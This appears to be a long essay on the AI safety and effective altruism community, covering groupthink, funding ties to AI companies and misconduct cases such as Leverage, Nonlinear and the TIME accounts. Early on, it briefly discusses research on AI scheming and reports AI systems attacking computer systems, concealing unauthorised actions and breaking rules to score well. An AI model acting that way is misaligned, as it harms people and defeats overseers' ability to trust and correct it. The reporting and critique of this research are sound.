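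Other critics worry about how researchers interpret their results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compared work on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers had believed that chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language, but closer study of one of them, Nim, suggested that he was largely copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers on "rogue" AI behaviour. Those authors belonged to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon, so they might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

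Part of this criticism is now out of date. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so staged experiments are no longer needed to show that such things happen. The criticism still applies to explanations of why they happen, because a model can break a rule to score well on a task without having any lasting plan.

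### Deference among newcomers

Student groups show how a community can become more uniform without anyone hiding a doubt. A former president of the effective altruism group at a selective American university described flying to San Francisco for a conference and a retreat three months after getting involved. At the retreat, almost everyone said that AI safety was the most important cause. The student, who knew too little to argue and had no time to read the counterarguments, went home convinced. People in the movement approved of the new opinion and asked for reasons only when the student stopped holding it.

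The same student later became an organiser and asked five people finishing an introductory course which problem they thought most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. The organiser urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced courses, although neither had a background in AI, and didn't follow up with the other three. If organisers do this every term, the group will agree more each year even if nobody changes their mind.

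This is one person's recollection from several years ago. The student also suspected that most of those who stayed already leaned that way when they arrived. One reply named a cause that organisers can address, which is that new AI safety researchers are easier to count than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Someone who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality said its workshops deliberately created a similar intensity, but used it to teach ways of thinking and never to argue for a cause.

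Newcomers to any science defer to more experienced researchers, and they would learn very slowly if they didn't. This deference does more harm when nobody admits to it, because a fellow who repeats a mentor's arguments as their own makes one opinion look like two. Saying "I think this because my mentor does" lets listeners judge how much weight to give the opinion.

### How much the field disagrees

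People in AI safety often argue in public, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the groupthink charge. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, though its chief executive has called for the industry to pace itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. He also thought a leaked draft of its proposed AI law was not clearly better than passing no law. Oliver Habryka, who runs the field's main forum and one of its main venues, closed an office partly because he no longer trusted the community he was helping. None of them has had to leave the field for saying such things, though less secure junior people may be more careful.

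Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, thinks arguments within AI safety are narrower than they look. Rao is an essayist who has long had friends among the rationalists but does not share their ideas. In his view, they express uncertainty well within a model but are bad at doubting the model itself. Someone may readily move from 80% confidence to 60%, but find it much harder to accept that another discipline or moral tradition offers an insight that no probability can express. On this account, even a fierce dispute about pausing AI may not challenge shared assumptions about which futures matter and who is entitled to set priorities.

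Rao's complaint is difficult to test, because almost any disagreement can seem narrow when compared with a broader one. The turn away from ambitious interpretability, for instance, changed a method but not the goal. Still, an organiser can check a reading list for the problem fairly quickly. If every author on the list gives a different probability of extinction but none doubts that such estimates are useful, the list covers less disagreement than it seems to.

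The basic worry about AI has also spread far beyond the community. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Few of them can have got this worry from living in a Berkeley group house. However, the survey comes from AI Impacts, which once worked from Lightcone's offices, and researchers with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. It also measures beliefs about the size of the danger, not the beliefs that guide a fellowship's spending, such as which research reduces that danger.

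Alexander, himself a prominent rationalist, was answering a different accusation, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products, distract from present harms or keep out competitors. He replied that their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that they mean what they say, but it doesn't answer a charge of groupthink, because sincere people can also fall into groupthink, as Kennedy's advisers did over Cuba.

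### Ties to the AI companies

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams argues that effective altruists are too closely tied to AI companies to restrain them, and too willing to let AI take charge of humanity's future. He wants "humanists" to take the lead instead. His article appeared on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

People behind at least three of the field's largest funders have had a stake in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. Alex Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that the IPO has created billionaires and multimillionaires among employees who are effective altruists or at least interested in the movement. These employees will probably provide part of the field's future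 funding.

People also move between funders and companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes his nearly seven years at the funder, where he came to lead the team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending. An early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He then joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

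Such ties can matter even when everyone is honest. A grantmaker who may want a job at a company, or whose friends own its shares, has some reason to prefer research the company finds useful over a campaign to shut it down. The companies' publication rules can also make their researchers look more united than they are, because readers see only the work that is cleared. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared.

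Ties to an industry don't always make people reluctant to oppose it. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 open letter, which asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Mowshowitz thinks the verdict on Anthropic depends on how hard the problem is. The company looks like a good place for a safety researcher to work if careful operations and good intentions are nearly enough, but if the problem goes well beyond Anthropic's methods, the outlook is grim whoever works there.

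Alexander's survey is less relevant to this dispute than it might seem. It suggests that the companies' money didn't create the fear of AI, since academics without that money are just as afraid. But Williams's complaint is that the ties have made the movement unable to stop the industry, and someone who is very frightened of AI can still prefer remedies that keep a friend's employer in business.

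### What an organiser can do

The easiest remedy is for the most senior person in the room to speak last. Fellows can also write down their answers to a question before discussing it, and a selection committee can submit its ratings before it meets. MATS at first kept its advisers' names private so that they would rate prospective mentors honestly. Such anonymity protects dissent but makes outside scrutiny harder. Flowers's experiment on leaders supports the general idea, but it studied student teams working on a short exercise, not a fellowship.

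Mentors from outside AI safety, such as cryptographers or experimental psychologists, may recognise an old method or a familiar mistake. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the studies of shared buildings, where people gained most from neighbours unlike themselves. Outsiders also take longer to vet. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently recruited a small team, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was "just so much easier". Mentors may also stop being outsiders. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that demand for advisers had pushed some academics into mechanistic interpretability, so a programme that recruits a professor to supervise its preferred topic may only gain another person who works on it. Programmes would do better to let outside mentors choose the research question.

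Janis recommended giving someone the job of arguing against the group's plan. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) later found that groups came up with more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. So an organiser should hire a real sceptic instead of assigning the role to a fellow. An organiser could also offer prizes, as effective altruists did in 2022 when they held a contest for criticism of their movement. It attracted 341 entries, 31 of which won money. A contest brings in objections that nobody would otherwise have written up, but insiders usually choose the winners, and nobody has to act on the criticism. A programme could at least promise to publish a reply to the best criticism and say what it will change.

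Conference reviewers don't depend on the AI safety community and may know earlier work that its members have missed. But they are unpaid and often rushed, and enough of them have given papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a machine learning conference, condemned the practice. Even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper, so if a fellow submits in week twelve, the reviews will arrive long after the programme ends. Fellows can post their work online immediately and also submit it to a conference. To get criticism while it can still affect the project, an organiser could pay two specialists from outside the field to read drafts in week eight.

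Coefficient Giving probably provides a shrinking share of the money from large donors, which should make it easier for a programme to survive one refusal. But a donor who asks Coefficient Giving for advice adds money without a second opinion, and money from the OpenAI Foundation would tie a programme more closely to a company. Each extra funder also means another application and another set of reports. A small programme probably gains most from one additional donor who decides independently, and from enough savings to finish the current cohort if the main funder leaves.

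Programmes can also protect approaches that have gone out of fashion while sharing everyone's results freely, which avoids the drawback that Rosenstock and colleagues found in limiting contact. MATS already does something like this when it accepts mentors with middling ratings to widen its range of research. Ten MATS places for ambitious interpretability would cost about $408,000, based on Ryan Kidd's estimate of the cost of each additional fellow. The work might well fail again, but the fellows would still be collecting evidence about the approach.

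## Personal risks when work, housing and funding overlap

When the same circle of people supplies someone's job, home, friends and next grant, refusing or reporting one member can put all of these at risk. For example, a fellow might rent a room from her employer, need a reference from her mentor and hope for a grant from the mentor's former housemate. If the mentor makes a sexual advance and she turns him down, she could lose the reference. If she reports him and people take his side, she may have to find a new job, a new home and new friends all at once. Both she and a housemate who saw what happened can foresee these risks, so they may keep quiet even if nobody threatens them.

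The mentor could lose the same things if he were falsely accused, which gives mutual friends a reason to do nothing when they aren't sure whom to believe.

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with troubled groups in or near the rationalist community. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of such groups, told Brennan that people can have very good or very bad experiences in the same organisation. She thought one of the main differences was whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

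### Leverage Research

At Leverage Research, which ran the first effective altruism summit, work, housing and funding seem to have overlapped almost completely. According to Brennan, its researchers all lived together to save money, and mostly socialised and dated within the group. Leverage provided their meals and transport and dealt with their post. Some felt helpless in the outside world after they left.

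Much of the researchers' work at Leverage was examining their own and each other's minds. They applied Leverage's general theory of psychology in "debugging" sessions that could last six hours or more. When these sessions caused mental health crises, Leverage handled those too. Researchers began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and many gradually came to believe in the occult. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

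These are the recollections of unnamed people, and Brennan's article includes no reply from Leverage. The interviewees didn't blame any one person, and they said some of Leverage's many small research groups stayed more or less normal to the end.

### Nonlinear's live-in staff

Nonlinear is a small organisation that has supported new AI safety projects. Two former employees, known as Alice and Chloe, had lived and travelled with its founders. Ben Pace published their complaints about pay, isolation and mistreatment in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023). He warned that he had mostly searched for negative information about the founders and had not tried to give a balanced picture.

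Nonlinear soon said it disputed 85 of the post's claims. In a long reply published later, it said the complaints came mostly from two of its 21 employees, who had wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted, and that one of them had accused many other people of abuse. About a week after his post, Pace announced he would not investigate further. Neither the post nor the reply came from a neutral investigator.

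Nonlinear valued one pay package at $70,000 to $75,000 a year, but this included travel costs on top of a salary of $1,000 a month. One reader objected that an employee can spend a salary however she likes, but can't do that with travel. By Nonlinear's valuation, only about a sixth of the package was cash, so someone could live quite well on it while she stayed and still be unable to save a deposit for a flat.

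Nonlinear also denied having told Alice not to spend time with her family. In an appendix, it said it had once advised her to postpone a family visit so she could meet some guests, and gave evidence that it had encouraged family contact at other times. The allegation and the denial both seem partly right.

The most worrying allegation against Nonlinear was that a founder, after hearing that a former employee might have complained, told her that a few messages could end her career in effective altruism. Nonlinear called the claims against it false and misleading. A newcomer would have to take such a threat seriously in a field where employers rely on the word of people they know, though it would be mostly empty in a large industry.

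### The accounts in TIME

In 2023, seven women told TIME that they had experienced misconduct connected to effective altruism, ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 people and checked the women's accounts against documents from the time and with people they had confided in. Many of the women wanted to stay anonymous because a small number of people and organisations control the best jobs.

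The most detailed case concerned a shared house in San Francisco. About a third of its residents were effective altruists, but it had no formal link to the movement. In late 2021, a former girlfriend accused one of the house's two leaders of sexual misconduct. His co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, and recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned against the co-leader. The man denied both allegations. He said his former girlfriend had first accused him months after a messy break-up, and that his co-leader was using the accusations to keep control of the house.

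The residents discussed what to do in a shared document. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, so there was a 27% to 96% chance that they were living with someone who had "done something horrible". For 31 housemates the arithmetic is correct:

*1 − 0.99³¹ ≈ 27% and 1 − 0.90³¹ ≈ 96%*

But this is the chance that at least one housemate has done it. The residents needed to know how likely it was that this man had, and the calculation leaves out what two women had told them about him.

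The residents brought in a mediator known in the community. Both women recall her casting doubt on their accounts and worrying about the man's career. She said that others had misrepresented her words, that she believed the women, and that she often advises against going to the police because it can be retraumatising. She recommended that both leaders step down, but only the man did. In another dispute, she had been involved with the accused man while advising on what should happen to him. She told TIME she didn't consider this an official mediation.

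Another woman said that an influential man arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, and that she learned there that she would be staying in his home. She says he made a sexual remark when she arrived. TIME didn't name him or print his side. If she had been given a hotel room, she could at least have left his home without having to find somewhere else to sleep that night.

Several of the women blamed the popularity of polyamory, which they said encouraged men with influence over careers to recruit younger women into uncomfortable relationships. Many people enter polyamorous relationships gladly, and TIME found no current data on how common they are. Organisers can address the difference in power without taking a position on polyamory.

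### Why some groups went wrong

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, and some of these groups did no apparent harm. The most extreme is a loose circle of vegan anarchists known as the Zizians, whom Brennan links to six violent deaths. As of August 2025, when Brennan wrote, several members were defendants in a criminal case, and a man had allegedly murdered the main witness. Brennan found no former members to interview and calls the article's account of the group's inner workings speculative. The article includes no reply from the accused.

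Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the groups' beliefs did much of the damage, whereas academics who study such groups often treat the beliefs as excuses for control by a leader. The Zizians, for example, had argued for years that people should always escalate when threatened. The person accused of murdering the witness seems to have had little contact with the group's central figure beyond reading her blog, so the killing is hard to explain by coercion.

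Rationalists admire people who act on the full implications of their beliefs, even if this means breaking rules. That can work well, and Brennan credits rationalists with being right early about COVID-19. But someone who has stopped trusting ordinary experts may start deferring to a confident friend. Belief in an approaching catastrophe also makes almost any sacrifice look small next to human extinction. People who want to help but can't get a job in AI safety may attach themselves to any project that accepts them.

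Brennan found that groups tended to work well when they had a task in the outside world, and badly when they spent most of their time analysing their members' feelings and motives. People in troubled groups recalled ten-hour conversations, including one about what it meant to eat the last chip. Residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, instead recalled learning to drive and getting programming jobs.

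Leverage offers the best test of this idea because its research groups had the same employer and similar living arrangements. The group that developed a cryptocurrency was among the more functional, while those that held long debugging sessions had a reputation, even inside Leverage, for being more like cults. However, Leverage was reluctant to fire people and moved poor fits between groups, so some groups may have collected people who were already in trouble. Members may also talk endlessly about their relationships because those relationships have already gone wrong.

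Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, is a partial counterexample to the idea that a practical goal protects a group's members from a leader who mistreats them. The camp had a demanding practical task, and one member was proud of having run a team of a dozen people. Interviewees still described sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. They mainly blamed the leader, who is accused of rape and whose reply the article doesn't include, and one had fond memories of the camp from times when he was away.

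Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, which made it easier to get interviews but makes the sample unusual. The article also focuses on groups that had gone wrong and compares them with only a few healthy ones. A stronger test would list every rationalist house and organisation in a given year and record how isolated and inward-looking each was before finding out what happened to its members.

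By Brennan's account, most research fellowships are reassuringly ordinary because fellows have to produce work that outsiders can judge. Like Leverage, MATS meets most of its fellows' daily needs, but it lasts only about three months and its mentors mostly work elsewhere, so fellows have less opportunity to lose touch with people outside the program.

### Is the problem worse than elsewhere?

Nobody seems to know how common misconduct is in this network. Julia Wise, who has long handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs the effective altruism movement's main conferences, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year. An EA Forum member judged that three to six of one year's cases clearly involved sexual misconduct, and compared them with figures from Harvard, Stanford and MIT.

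| Reports to a central office | Share of the community per year |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism, cases clearly involving sexual misconduct | 0.03–0.13% |
| The three universities, all disclosures | 0.6–2% |
| The three universities, formal investigations | 0.09–0.17% |

These numbers are a poor guide to how often misconduct happens. A university can require staff to pass on what they hear, while an effective altruist can tell a friend or leave without making a report. The same Forum member pointed out that Durham University rose to near the top of British rankings for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier.

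One woman replied that people had made unwelcome or inappropriate advances to her at more than half of the ten or so effective altruism conferences she had attended, but at none of about 20 other professional conferences. She had not reported any of the advances. Another commenter, who worked in Washington, said drunken groping was normal at work events there. She said that when something similar happened to her at an AI policy event linked to effective altruism, the organisers responded better than she would have expected in industry.

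A survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex avoids the problem of unreported cases. Of the women who identified as effective altruists, 18% reported having ever been sexually harassed at work, compared with 20% of other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. These figures cover the women's whole lives, so many of the incidents probably happened before they had heard of effective altruism.

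In *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women, non-binary and trans people in EA*, CEA's community health team said it would gather better evidence. Roughly 40 interviews followed, but the Forum member who made the university comparison could find no published results from them. In *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*, Moss (2023) invited effective altruists to answer a separate survey on harassment and gender-related experiences. A survey can pick up unreported incidents, though people who have incidents to report may be more likely to answer.

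A reliable comparison of misconduct rates in Berkeley's AI safety community and elsewhere would help a woman deciding whether to move there. Organisers need it less, because people risk a lot by reporting someone who controls their home and their next job, even if misconduct is rarer there.

### Quieter costs in Berkeley

In February 2023, a visitor to Berkeley interviewed fewer than ten people about what they found hard to say or think there, and talked more casually with about 30. Most were involved in AI alignment to some extent. The visitor turned some of these conversations into short anonymous accounts, which the people concerned checked. The visitor chose some accounts because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such feelings are.

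One young researcher avoided asking stupid questions because he had come to find mentors and collaborators and feared they would dismiss him if he seemed unintelligent. Another felt hurt when he wasn't invited to parties, because the friends who gave them were also competing with him for jobs and money. His concern was partly practical, since people can make professional contacts at parties. A third person, for example, got into an office party through a chance conversation and met several prominent alignment researchers there.

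Others held back criticism of employers. One softened his opinion of a badly run organisation because he doubted he could find equally useful work outside the community. Another had doubts about Anthropic but didn't raise them with friends who worked there, partly because he might apply for a job there himself. Someone who wondered whether effective altruism did more harm than good found this hard to think through because most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement, and he was trying to make friends outside it.

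Several of them, including the researcher who was afraid of asking questions, had partly changed their minds by the time the accounts appeared. Another participant in an alignment programme described his first week in Berkeley as finally coming home. But work and social life do seem to overlap unusually closely there. A reader who had made several working visits said that more than a quarter of the guests at nearly every social event came from the same office, and that this hadn't happened in Boston, Oxford or Washington.

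Organisers can make it less risky for fellows to ask simple questions by having senior people ask some too. They can also give fellows someone to consult who has no say in their reference or extension. A research manager who reports to the mentor only partly fills that role.

### Conduct rules at a creator bootcamp

Transformer reported that Plz Don't Kill Us, the July 2026 creator bootcamp, had a conduct policy written by its organiser, Ronny Fernandez. The policy discouraged relationships between people with unequal power, banned new romances with fellows during the programme and required people to disclose existing ones. Fernandez declined to share the text.

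The bootcamp had no HR department. When the reporter asked who enforced the policy, Fernandez mentioned a community health lead, whom the article doesn't name. He was publicly dating one of the fellows and said the relationship had begun before the programme. The policy required only disclosure in such cases. Transformer reported no complaint about this relationship or about anyone's conduct.

The rules sound sensible, but outsiders can't read them, and the person who wrote them also helped choose the fellows. Fellows need to know before they arrive who would hear a complaint about an organiser and whether that person can overrule the organiser. This mattered more than at an ordinary course because fellows who lost their place also lost their housing.

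A ban that ends with the programme ends too soon, since a fellow may need a reference or an introduction for a year afterwards. Organisers and mentors could agree to extend the ban at least until they have no say in the fellow's next job or grant.

### What the community health team can do

*Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) is the fullest public account of how the movement handles complaints. It lists 20 anonymised cases from roughly 2021, although it gives the total as 19. Wise's team barred someone from events or an online group in three cases, and took no action or declined to help in four. In three others, it advised funders about a person or a grant, so a complaint can affect someone's income as well as their access to events.

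Some cases ended fairly well. In one, a participant in an organisation's programme felt uncomfortable about sexual or romantic contact with a staff member from before they were at the same organisation. Wise spoke to the staff member and to people who could monitor the situation. The staff member apologised, and both said they were relieved.

Confidentiality is the main limit on what the team can do. Wise describes "Steve", a composite of several real people. His former partner found him intimidating, and others complained that he was pushy, but none of them would let Wise tell him who had spoken. She kept him out of CEA's conferences without being able to explain why. This protects the people who complained, but Steve can't defend himself, and Wise admits that such decisions will sometimes be unfair. Universities sometimes break confidentiality to protect others, but Wise refuses to because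 she thinks people would stop coming forward.

Wise also candidly describes weighing the field's shortage of talent against the danger of letting productive people get away with bad behaviour. A newcomer might reasonably worry about how she would weigh the two in a case involving a prominent researcher. Wise later clarified that she wanted to give people "a second or third chance" after things like inappropriate comments, not after assault.

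One person who used the team wrote in *My experience with the Community Health team* that its existence was an enormous relief and that it had put protections in place for others. A later case inside CEA went much worse. In November 2024, an employee sent HR and several senior staff a document that included an account of a colleague's rape, which had nothing to do with work. The colleague learned of the document only because one recipient told her. According to her, the community health team tried to step in, but CEA told it this was an HR matter. Nobody acted for about nine months.

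After she complained, an outside lawyer concluded that the document was harassment. CEA imposed a no-contact order, but the two would still have shared an office and attended the same events, so she resigned. On appeal, a second outside investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. By her account, the investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the document as harassment but ignored it. The man left, and CEA paid her a settlement that allowed her to speak publicly. Its chief executive apologised and said staff had focused on the man's complaints in the document about a colleague.

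### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate. The evidence comes from individual cases. The Leverage case supports the advice, but the San Francisco house was not tied to an employer and still handled an accusation badly, while Benton House seems to have done its residents good. Separate housing mainly helps someone who needs to leave a job, and does less for someone who needs to get away from a housemate. A programme that has to provide rooms could put someone other than the director or mentors in charge of them, and keep a spare room elsewhere so it can separate two people before deciding who is right.

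Published conduct rules help people recognise which behaviour they can object to. The woman who had received advances at conferences said she didn't report them mainly because she didn't know what the community allowed, and she thought behaviour had improved since the community health team clarified the rules. But rules don't ensure that managers act. CEA had already strengthened its anti-harassment policy after an earlier case, and the policy required managers to respond to suspected harassment.

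The CEA case is also the best argument for giving people someone independent to report to. That person should work for a different organisation, have no romantic or financial tie to anyone involved, and be able to bring in an outside investigator without the director's permission. In the San Francisco house, the mediator came from the same community as everyone else. Several small programmes could share the cost of a professional. Independence doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since CEA's first outside review still ended with the complainant resigning.

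Disclosing a relationship is only useful if it changes who makes the decisions. Someone else should decide on the admission, stipend and housing of a partner, close friend or housemate, and handle any complaint by or about them. Joel Becker's decision not to give money to Mox, his housemates' hub, shows that people in the field can do this voluntarily.

Paying fellows who leave early has the least direct evidence, because no programme seems to have tested it, but it addresses the problem Van Nostrand described. A programme could promise a month's stipend and travel home to anyone who leaves, without asking why. If six of 120 fellows took a $5,000 payment, it would cost $30,000 plus travel, probably less than 1% of the cohort's total cost. A few people might take the money just because they were bored. The programme should pay it from a fund that the fellow's mentor doesn't control, and put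 the promise in the offer letter so that nobody has to ask for it after something has gone wrong.
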